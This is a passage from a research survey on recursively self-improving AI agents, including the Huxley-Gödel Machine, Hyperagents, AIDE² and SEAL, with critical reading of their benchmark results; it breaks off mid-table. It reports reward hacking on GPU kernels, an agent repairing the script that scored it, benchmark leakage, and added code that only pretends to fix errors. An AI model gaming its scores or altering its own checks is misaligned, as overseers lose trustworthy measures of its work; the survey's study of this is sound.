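| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Clade total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 36 of 80 | 45% |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 44 of 80 | 55% |

If cost and speed are equal, SICA's rule ranks A above B. The DGM would pick A almost three times as often as B if they had the same number of working children. Under HGM's rule, B's draw beats A's about 90% of the time when τ is 1, and about 96% of the time when half the budget is left and τ is 2. HGM favors B because A's edits have tended to produce worse agents, while B's descendants have improved on B. In a real run, the same draw would also include every other agent in the tree, including the children of A and B.

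HGM also decides separately when to test and when to edit. SICA and the DGM test each new agent on a batch of tasks immediately, while HGM assigns one task at a time and favours agents that have done well so far. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. CMP concerns the best descendant, but HGM estimates it with an average, the clade's pass rate. Testing the better agents more often moves that average closer to the pass rate of the best members.

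Wang and colleagues report that this estimate predicts the best descendant much better than an agent's own score does, with weighted correlations of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. To avoid using the answer in the prediction, they left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained the best descendant. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, because each method's correlation comes from its own search tree, so the trees differ as well as the predictors. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench figure falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. The estimate also has an advantage over a new agent's score because it uses the results of descendants that the search has already created and tested.

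### What the theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change helps. Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, prove that a program that knew the true CMP could make the same decisions without the proofs. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it runs or what happened before.
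- The budget is finite and known. Each edit uses exactly one unit, and searching for proofs uses none.
- The Gödel machine has full knowledge of the function it is maximizing.

In this setting, a Gödel machine chooses between a parent agent and its new child, and the one it keeps produces the next child. It can never return to an earlier ancestor, so the final agent must belong to the clade of the one it keeps. The expected final score from keeping an agent is therefore that agent's CMP. A program that always keeps the agent with the higher CMP, and the parent in a tie, makes the choice a proof would have justified.

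HGM only estimates CMP, so the guarantee does not apply. An agent with one excellent child and four broken ones may have a lower combined pass rate than an agent with five mediocre children, even though it has the best descendant. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* points out that for a new agent with no tests, the formula gives a distribution centred on 50%, regardless of its code. The theorem does not limit how much these errors can worsen the result. It also assumes that each agent's score is known, whereas most of HGM's work is measuring scores. Even with the true CMP, HGM would find only the best agent for the chosen benchmark.

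### Scores, CPU hours and transfer

Wang and colleagues started all three methods from the same initial agent and allowed each one 800 task runs. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini did the tasks. On Polyglot, they used a large and a small version of the open model Qwen3-Coder.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU hours | Polyglot | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
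| SICA | 50.0% | failed partway | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA's SWE-bench run kept exceeding the model's context window after 360 task runs, so its score there comes from less than half the budget. HGM's lead over the DGM is smaller than it looks in percentages. On SWE-bench, HGM solved 34 tasks and the DGM solved 32. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a subset of 59 tasks, which would make HGM's lead there two tasks as well. Each method has only one reported result, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

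It is unclear how much of HGM's large saving in CPU hours comes from the clade estimate. All three methods had the same allowance of task runs, but HGM also starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free, which could explain some of the saving. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues would have needed to run HGM with each agent's own score in place of the clade estimate and everything else the same, and they do not report such a run.

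In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested this agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, 93 of which are also in Verified. Still using GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.1% of the other 207 tasks, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent. The gain on these held-out tasks was about two-thirds the size of the gain on the tasks that guided the search.

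With the stronger GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, the agent solved 48.8% of the 207 new tasks and 57.3% of all 300. The best officially checked entry on the leaderboard, the human-designed SWE-agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 48.3% and 56.7%. The paper bases its claim of "human-level" agent design on this comparison, but the difference is one or two tasks, and the agents ran on different models. There is also no score for the initial agent with GPT-5, so the test shows that the evolved scaffold works with the larger model but not how much it adds.

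### The Mendel Gödel Machine changes the evidence for each edit

The much higher SWE-bench and Polyglot scores mentioned earlier belong to a successor of HGM. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's sampling rule but changes what the agent sees when it edits itself. Earlier systems usually show it one failed attempt. MGM can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or how an agent from another branch handled the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the failing one can adopt what worked.

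The base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is much stronger than those in the earlier experiments. Before any self-improvement, the agent solved 68.3% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, well above the 56.7% that HGM had reached with GPT-5 mini. The useful comparison is with HGM on the same model, from the same start, with 200 tests and 24 edits each:

| Benchmark | Initial agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
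| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

On SWE-bench, MGM leads by only three tasks. Its lead on Polyglot is much larger, and the agents evolved there also differed on benchmarks not used in the search. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder, HGM's agent fell from 16.7% to 13.3% while MGM's rose to 26.7%. The evidence behind an edit may therefore matter at least as much as the choice of parent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few repeats. This matters because, in one of their controls, MGM without the comparisons between branches scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below HGM, even though it still had more evidence than HGM.

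### Choosing with fewer tests, or none

Running benchmark tasks takes up most of the time and money in these searches. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, have a language model compare agents by reading their code. Their system, SIFT, shows the judge two complete programs at a time and records which it prefers. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a strength θ such that

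P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j).

SIFT picks parents by combining their rank on this scale with their rank on actual tests, and it favours agents it has not often built on. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, compared with $6.00 for running 50 Polyglot tasks.

With o3-mini doing the tasks, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, and three further runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The judge seems to help, since SIFT reached 29.8% without it, but that was a single run. The judge in the best run, GPT-5.4, is a stronger model than o3-mini, so the agent did not rely only on its own judgment to improve. Most of the time savings came from running edits and tests in parallel.

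Reading code can also reveal problems that a small test misses. On TerminalBench, a set of long tasks in a command-line terminal, SIFT's search compared agents on 50 tasks. Fu and colleagues then ran selected agents three times on all 89:

| Agent | Search score | Average on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest search score | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

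The agent with the highest search score was no better than the starting agent. Its main new feature, a step that checks its own work, was switched off by default, as the judge pointed out from the code. One HGM edit that Wang and colleagues highlight also adds inert code, an "automated error resolution" step that logs what it would do without fixing anything.

When the weaker GPT-5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the overall ranking was almost as accurate, but the judge ordered pairs among its top five correctly only half the time, no better than chance. A weaker judge may therefore be good enough to guide a search but not to pick the best version.

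*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a way to predict an edit's value before running it. A linear formula combines the parent's test score with eight numbers computed from the text of the edit. At each step, the agent proposes eight edits, and the program runs only the one with the highest prediction. The study compares this with a version of HGM's rule over twelve runs per setting, with the same total number of tests and a final score on held-out tasks:

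| Model and benchmark | Initial agent | HGM's rule | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

On HumanEval+, a set of short Python programming problems, the 95% interval for the prediction method's advantage with GPT-4o runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the two methods may be equally good. The predictions correlated only weakly with measured results, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. Labelling example edits to fit the formula also used 66% of the tests on Polyglot and 72% on HumanEval+. In the same results, HGM's rule improved held-out scores by about four to seven points in all four settings.

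Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, remove benchmark tasks from the search altogether. Their system, ELITE, has a model read the agent's code and propose seven improvements, then builds each one separately from the same parent. The model reads the resulting programs, works out which changes are compatible, and rewrites those as a single child. Fixed checks confirm that the child runs and can call its tools, but it attempts no benchmark task before it becomes the next parent. On the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three runs of each method gave these average scores:

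| Method | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

The DGM and HGM used the 60 Pro tasks to guide their searches, so luck or overfitting may explain part of their small lead on those tasks. Their gains of more than 26 points almost disappeared on the other two benchmarks, while ELITE kept some of its gain on both.

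Doing without tests still has drawbacks. In a single run, ELITE picked one of the seven programs by its score on 30 Pro tasks instead of merging them. The final agent scored 91.7% on Pro, six points more than standard ELITE, but did worse on Verified and Polyglot. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE finished 4.4 points behind the DGM on Pro. The fixed checks can catch a program that fails to run, but not one that runs and solves fewer tasks. When the researchers later tested the successive agents from one run, the score had fallen twice. ELITE had no results that would reveal the drops, so it had kept building on the weaker agents.

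## Whether the improver gets better in Hyperagents and AIDE²

The DGM, SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine all produced agents that solve more tasks. It remained largely unclear whether those agents also became better at improving agents, because the main evidence was the DGM's fixed-improver control, which had one run per version on SWE-bench. Two systems from 2026 tested this more directly. Hyperagents let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, then compared the old and new procedures on the same job. AIDE² took an agent that its search had discovered and let it run the search itself.

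### A task agent and a meta agent in one program

The DGM's developers expected an agent that got better at coding to also get better at editing its own code. That doesn't follow outside programming, because learning to judge research papers does not teach an agent to edit Python. People also wrote the DGM's fixed proposal step for failed coding tasks, so it makes little sense for tasks without patches or unit tests.

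Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore separated the two jobs in *Hyperagents*, published in March 2026 and revised in November. A task agent answers the questions, and a meta agent edits code. Both belong to one program, called a hyperagent, and the meta agent may edit any part of that program, including itself. Jenny Zhang is the first author of both this paper and the DGM paper, and the *Hyperagents* group includes researchers at Meta.

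Both agents start out very simple. The task agent makes a single model call and returns the response. The meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The editor can already replace an exact piece of text, a feature the DGM had to discover. The meta agent can also read how earlier versions did on the training tasks, but it has no instruction to do so.

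The foundation models, the tasks, the evaluation and the number of iterations stay fixed. So does the rule for choosing which agent to build on, which is the DGM's rule with one change:

w = σ(10 · (α − m)) · 1 / (1 + n).

As before, α is an agent's score and n is the number of its working children. The midpoint m, which used to be 50%, is now the average of the three best scores so far. If those scores are 90%, 85% and 80%, the first agent is 65% more likely to become a parent than the third, other things equal. With the old midpoint, it would have been only 3% more likely.

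Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. In a side experiment, they also let the agent rewrite the selection rule, starting from random choice. In every run, it produced a version of a textbook formula that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The final agents from these runs had a median score of 0.491 averaged over two kinds of task, compared with 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the human-written rule. These differences could be due to chance, and they are no evidence that the agent found a better rule than the human-written one.

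### Scores in coding, paper review and robot training

Hyperagents raised its median score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7% over five runs, using the same models and number of iterations (80) as the DGM, which had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains are about equal, so an editable improver brought no visible advantage in the field the DGM was built for. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) later reported a leak through the git history in both systems' Polyglot test environments. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the leak, though the older models in the original experiments may not have exploited it.

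The other tasks are further from programming. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot training, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but the final test required a reward that gets the robot's torso as high as possible. A reward that makes the robot jump works better than the obvious choice of rewarding height directly, which teaches it to stand tall and still.

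Each version ran five times for 100 iterations, working on both tasks at once. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% (59–75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed improver: the initial meta agent makes every edit | 0% (0–13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive: each new agent replaces the last | 0% (0–56) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
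| Original DGM | 0% (0–51) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| DGM with a proposal step that people adapted to these tasks | 59% (57–65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-made solution | 63% | 0.348 |

Correct formatting can account for about 50 points of the rise from 0% to 71% in paper review. Zhang and colleagues point out that the initial agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so any agent that gets the format right can expect about 50% without judging the papers. The other 21 points required some skill at predicting past committees' decisions, which is different from writing good reviews, and the model may remember some of the outcomes.

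Only the comparison with the fixed improver bears on recursion, and it is stronger evidence than the DGM's version of the same control. Hyperagents beat the fixed improver on both tasks at the 5% significance level. With five pairs of runs, the developers' rank test can reach that level only if all five pairs favor the same system, so Hyperagents won all five on each task.

However, the fixed improver was a very weak baseline. In its median run, a hundred rounds of editing never produced a paper reviewer with readable answers. Its prompt told it to change the code but didn't tell it to look at the results, which a person could have corrected by adding a sentence. The adapted DGM gives a rough idea of how much such help matters. People rewrote its proposal step so that a model would read reports on the new tasks, and its scores came close enough to those of Hyperagents that the difference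 could be chance. Hyperagents therefore automated work that an engineer would otherwise have had to do for each new field. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the resulting improver is better than one people can easily build.

The edits to the meta agent fit this reading. Later versions read the evaluation files before changing anything, kept a table of scores by generation, and planned smaller changes when few iterations remained. They also wrote notes to a memory file. One entry records that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and scored only 52%, because the previous edit had overcorrected a reviewer that was too harsh. In an earlier note, the meta agent concluded that checklists and explicit decision rules work better than telling the model to be "rigorous". On the robot task, the most important change was adding a list of the simulator's valid variables, which stopped the agent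 from writing rewards that used nonexistent ones.

*MetaShare* (2026) criticizes the memory as too haphazard. An agent's notes have no fixed format and pass only to its descendants, so agents on other branches may repeat the same failed idea. The search records each agent's score but not which mechanisms helped or hurt.

### The transfer test on Olympiad grading

A better test of an improver is a task it has not worked on before. Zhang and colleagues chose grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The agent receives a problem, a candidate solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of solutions on which it agrees with human experts.

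They measured each meta agent M by what it could do for a given task agent A in k attempts:

imp@k(M, A) = score of the best new task agent − score of A.

The best new agent is the one that scores highest on a validation set, and the scores used in the measure come from separate test tasks. The meta agent stays fixed throughout, so the measure reflects its initial skill and excludes anything it might learn during the run. If A scores 10% and the best of 50 new agents scores 45%, imp@50 is 0.35.

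The meta agents under test came from the five earlier runs on paper review and robots. From each run, the developers took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most on it, giving less credit for gains that came many generations later:

G(i) = average over descendants j of (α_j − α_i) · 0.6^d,

where d is the number of generations between i and j. This resembles the Huxley-Gödel Machine's idea of judging an agent by its family, with one important difference. Subtracting the agent's own score removes the credit that a strong agent would get just for passing on good code.

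A hyperagent contains a task agent as well as a meta agent, and either could be responsible for a gain. The November revision added an experiment that separates them. The developers removed from each transferred hyperagent every edit to one part or the other, then ran 50 iterations of each combination:

| What they transferred | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
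| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Transferring only the meta agent was enough to get the whole benefit. The worst of the five runs that did this gained 0.55, while the best run with neither part transferred gained 0.13. One run with only the task agent transferred gained 0.56, but the other four gained 0.19 or less. This is a swap test as defined earlier, because the old and new improvers started from the same task agent, had the same number of iterations, and produced agents that were tested on held-out tasks. It is the clearest evidence from any of these systems that a search produced a better improver, and that the improvement was useful on tasks other than those used in the search.

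When the developers repeated the transfer with agents from the adapted DGM, the median gain was zero. Those agents had done well on paper review and robotics using a proposal step that people had written, but what they had learned did not help them improve a grader.

The swap test gave the meta agents the same number of iterations, but not necessarily the same amount of computation. A later meta agent may make more model calls per iteration than the original, up to a time limit, so part of its advantage could come from extra computation. Zhang and colleagues list a comparison with equal computation as future work. A run of 100 iterations on paper review and robots used about 84 million tokens, including 33 million for editing.

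The low starting point also makes the gain look more impressive. The initial grader scored zero, again because of its answer format. According to one evolved grader's instructions, the two most common grades each account for about 35% of solutions, so an agent that always gave one of those grades in the right format would already score about 35%. The transferred meta agents did much better, roughly matching ProofAutoGrader, a human-written grader that scored 67% on the same test. But the original meta agent mostly failed at the first step, so the test shows a large difference between an improver that checks its results and one that doesn't, but can't show whether a competent improver would get better.

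### The head start shrinks in longer runs

If better improvers kept producing better improvers, the advantage of a transferred hyperagent should grow over time. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on Olympiad grading for 200 iterations and let the meta agent change. The median score was 64% for runs that started from transferred hyperagents and 61% for runs that started from the initial agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

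Earlier learning saved the transferred hyperagents time but hardly raised their final score. The run that started from scratch caught up because it developed its own ways of reading results and keeping notes. The transferred hyperagents had reached 63% after 50 iterations with a fixed meta agent. With 200 iterations and a meta agent they could keep rewriting, they reached 64%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that gains are harder to get near the top of a scale, which is fair, since human-written graders didn't score much higher either. In another run, they combined ProofAutoGrader with a transferred meta agent, and 200 iterations raised the grader's score on the test tasks from 67% to 70%. On the full benchmark, part of which had guided the search, the score rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. ProofAutoGrader tended to grade solutions as either fully correct or worthless. The new version recognized 43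 of the "almost correct" solutions instead of 13, but missed more of the correct ones.

Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations in all these experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the more general problem that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The abstract of the Hyperagents paper includes the phrase "self-accelerating progress" as a potential outcome, but its developers say that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and the long runs support their caution.

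### AIDE² and its hidden grade

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, starts from a much stronger improver. It works on agents that do research engineering. Each agent is given some code and a number to raise, tries changes, and submits the best version. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent works on one task, such as training a model, solving a combinatorial puzzle or improving another agent's prompts. It drafts solutions, repairs broken ones and refines promising ones, and it sees a public score after each attempt. When it has spent a fixed number of dollars, it chooses one solution to hand in. The program scores this solution on private data that the agent has never seen, and the agent's grade is the average over all T tasks:

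g(a) = (1/T) · Σ (private score of a's solution on task t).

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The program grades the rewrite, which becomes the new best if its grade is higher.

The private grade discourages tricks that work only on the public score. About a quarter of the rewrites that the loop graded and rejected had beaten the current best on the public score. But the grade is hidden only from the research agent. The outer loop uses it to accept or reject every rewrite, so the final grade is biased towards lucky results, like any other score that guides a search.

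AIDE²'s fixed budget covers both model calls and running solutions. This addresses a weakness in the DGM experiments, where the best agents made several attempts at each task and cost more to run. In AIDE², an agent that makes more attempts has to spend less on each.

AIDE-human, an agent that people at Weco developed over two years, did all the rewriting in the main run and never changed. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits, but the accepted agents did none of the editing. The main run can therefore show that the research agents improved repeatedly, but not that the agent rewriting them got better at it.

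### Seven accepted rewrites and four outside benchmarks

The first research agent, AIDE-0, was a simplified version of an older Weco agent. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above AIDE-human's 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

These figures alone would be weak evidence of a real gain. In the earlier example of 99 useless changes, luck produced about four acceptances and a gain of about 7.5 points. The three runs here accepted seven, two and four changes, and the main run also gained 7.5 points. But the example assumed an error of three points per grade. With an error of one point, luck would explain only about 2.5 points. Srikanth and colleagues say only that differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are small compared with the variation between runs.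 Many of the real proposals were clearly harmful, so luck could have contributed less than in the example, but only tests on other tasks can show how much of the gain was real.

These tests used four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. ALE-Bench contains optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench asks agents to change research code. In the WeatherBench 2 task, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any in the search. AIDE-47 and AIDE-85 are the agents that the loop accepted at steps 47 and 85. The table gives the standard error after each score.

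| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE-0 | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE-47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE-85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE-85 is a real improvement over AIDE-0. It leads by more than three standard errors on the first three benchmarks. It also does better on the weather benchmark, though that result comes from one task with three runs per agent.

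The comparison with AIDE-human is more mixed than the paper's "matches or exceeds" suggests. AIDE-85 is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but AIDE-human did no better there than the simplified AIDE-0, so two years of human work had apparently not helped with that kind of problem. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, AIDE-85 and AIDE-human perform about equally well. On the weather task, both discovered agents found nearly the same good solution in every run, while AIDE-human found a comparable one at most once. Even so, catching up with an expert-built agent in eight days is impressive.

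The table also shows that most of the improvement came by step 47. The two rewrites that the loop accepted afterwards raised the grade and the ALE-Bench score but barely changed the scores on the other three benchmarks.

Much of the gain seems to come from shorter prompts. AIDE-0 puts every earlier solution and its output into each prompt, so its prompts keep growing. AIDE-85 uses a short summary instead, which cut the typical prompt by a factor of seven on MLE-Bench and about 50 on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. When the budget is in dollars, the savings pay for more attempts. The two agents also search differently. AIDE-0 always builds on the highest-scoring solution and can get stuck on one idea. AIDE-85 divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and complete rewrites, and every five steps it continues its best solution under a different strategy.

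These changes also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE-85, while Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, scored 1796 with AIDE-0. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about equally well with either agent. A good scaffold may matter less when the model can already do the task.

AIDE-85's new code includes a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution because of one lucky high score, but the rule never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the held-out runs. Another edit repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case on a task as failed whenever one failed. The researchers present this repair as good behaviour because the agent fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair may also have raised the agent's score without making it better at research. It cannot explain the results on the outside benchmarks,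 but it shows that an agent's code could affect how the program scored the agent.

### Less reward hacking on GPU code

A search that keeps whatever scores best might produce agents that cheat more. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this using KernelBench, in which an agent writes faster versions of small programs for graphics processors, called kernels. The agent saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real models, which gave 38 combinations of kernel and program.

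A combination counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster on its own and then either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. For example, a kernel that runs twice as fast alone but slows training down would count. The rate was 55% for AIDE-0, 39% for both AIDE-47 and AIDE-human, and 32% for AIDE-85.

The fall from 55% to 32% is about two standard errors if the 38 combinations are independent, so it is probably real. The difference between AIDE-85 and AIDE-human is only about three combinations and could easily be chance. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a company blog's summary of Weco's first announcement in July, gives somewhat different rates (63% for AIDE-0, 34% for AIDE-85 and 42% for AIDE-human) but the same ranking.

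Private grading is a plausible cause, because it favors agents whose solutions also work on data they haven't seen. AIDE-85 also adds a reminder to each coding prompt that a private test will decide the score. But a kernel that is no faster to begin with can't count as reward hacking, so a lower rate could reflect either fewer speedups or more honest engineering. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which rewrites produced the change.

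### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the search had produced a better improver by having a discovered agent run the outer loop. They call this the ignition test because they think self-improvement can accelerate only if the discovered agents run the loop better than the agent that discovered them.

AIDE² used AIDE-47, the best agent after the first 50 steps, as the improver in three independent runs of 50 steps each, and AIDE-human as the improver in three more. All six runs started from the same research agent, also AIDE-47, so only the improver differed. Like the transfer test in Hyperagents, this test swaps the improver, but it compares AIDE-47 with an improver that was already good.

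The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE-47 as the improver and 0.782 with AIDE-human. The average came close to its final level after about 20 steps with AIDE-47 and about 40 with AIDE-human. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive on both speed and final grade, and conclude only that AIDE-47 showed no obvious loss of ability in the new role.

Three runs per driver were very unlikely to give a clear answer. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run by one driver had beaten every run by the other, a two-sided rank test would give p = 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A t-test can give a lower p-value, but with three runs each it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were about three times the standard deviation between runs. A smaller but still valuable advantage would usually go undetected.

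A ceiling could also have hidden a difference. In the main run, AIDE-human had continued from AIDE-47 to a grade of 0.778, almost the same as the two averages in the ignition test. If the remaining tasks were too hard for Gemini 3 Flash within the budget, even an excellent driver would have finished near 0.78. Speed would then be the better measure, and the 20 steps against 40 the more interesting result. But the researchers would need to fix the target grade in advance, because where an average curve seems to flatten is a matter of judgment.

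Another problem is that nobody had AIDE-0, the agent AIDE-47 descends from, drive the outer loop for comparison. If AIDE-0 would have done much worse than AIDE-47, then the search did produce a better improver, which happened to match AIDE-human. But if AIDE-0 would have done just as well, 47 steps of rewriting made no difference to this skill. Only the first case would be recursive improvement, and the ignition test can't distinguish it from the second.

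Hyperagents and AIDE² therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. A search can turn an improver that ignores its results into a competent one, and the new skill carries over to other tasks. But the improvers found by search did not beat the competent ones that people built, the adapted DGM and AIDE-human, by a margin that rules out chance.

The number of runs needed for a decisive experiment depends on the smallest advantage worth detecting. Each driver needs about 17 runs for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage equal to the standard deviation between runs, and about 64 for an advantage half that size. The main run took eight days for about 100 steps, so 17 runs of 50 steps for each of two drivers would take roughly 136 days one after another, or four days if they all ran in parallel. Another 17 runs with AIDE-0 as the driver would show whether the search had improved the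 improver.

The final agents would also have to be tested on tasks that the search didn't use, since a driver might just be better at finding grades that are high by chance. At the spending limits that Srikanth and colleagues used, testing one agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and the weather task costs up to $875, or about $45,000 for all 51 agents. They call the cost of a definitive comparison prohibitive. Most of it would come from the runs themselves, because every proposed rewrite has to work through the full set of research tasks before it gets a grade.

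## SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

Unlike the systems described so far, which improved the program around a foundation model and left its weights alone, SEAL keeps the program fixed and changes the weights. Researchers at MIT released it in June 2025. The model writes the text for its next round of fine-tuning. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call this text a self-edit and compare it to the notes a student makes before an exam, because rewriting facts from a lecture or textbook makes them easier to learn.

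### The two loops

SEAL starts from a context C, such as a passage of text, and a test τ, such as a set of questions about the passage. In the inner loop, a model with weights θ reads C and writes a self-edit SE. Fine-tuning on the self-edit produces an updated copy of the model:

θ′ = FineTune(θ, SE).

The copy then takes the test, and the self-edit earns a reward:

r = 1 if θ′ does better on τ than θ, and r = 0 otherwise.

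The outer loop trains the model to write self-edits that earn more reward. This is awkward because r comes out of a whole cycle of fine-tuning and testing, so there is no way to calculate how a small change in θ would change it. Zweiger and colleagues treat each measured reward as a fixed number. For N contexts with M self-edits each, the direction in which to move the weights is then approximately

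(1 / NM) · Σ r(i, j) · ∇ log p(SE(i, j) | C(i)),

where p is the probability that the model writes that self-edit for that context. Every self-edit with a reward of 0 drops out of the sum. The rest of the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning on the successful self-edits, so the outer loop does exactly that. The method is a form of rejection sampling: generate several candidates, throw away the failures and imitate the successes.

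The researchers also tried GRPO and PPO, two more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms, but found training with them unstable. A self-edit that helps one version of the model may not help the next, so its reward quickly goes out of date. SEAL therefore writes and tests new self-edits in every round instead of reusing old ones.

### One passage through the loop

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with human-written questions and answers. Suppose one passage describes a harbor town that built a lighthouse in 1871 after a shipwreck. Given a prompt to list the passage's implications, the model writes five different lists. One might include "Ships had no lighthouse to guide them into the harbor in 1870."

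The program fine-tunes three copies of the model on each of the five lists, using different random seeds. Each copy answers about five questions without seeing the passage, and GPT-4.1 checks its answers against the reference answers. If the lists' average scores are 40%, 33%, 60%, 47% and 53%, the program keeps the third list and discards the other four, along with all 15 copies. In this experiment, only the best self-edit counts as a success, even if several helped.

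After 50 passages, the program fine-tunes the model on the 50 winning lists, each paired with the prompt that produced it. This is meant to teach the model what a useful list looks like for any passage. Each passage has so few questions that some lists will win by luck, but a better style of self-edit should still win more often. One round takes 750 fine-tuning runs, which take about six hours on two H100 graphics processors.

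### What two rounds of training added

Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 974 questions about 200 held-out passages. In one setting, the model studied a single passage and answered questions about it. In the other, it trained on all 200 passages together, with five self-edits for each, before answering any questions.

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
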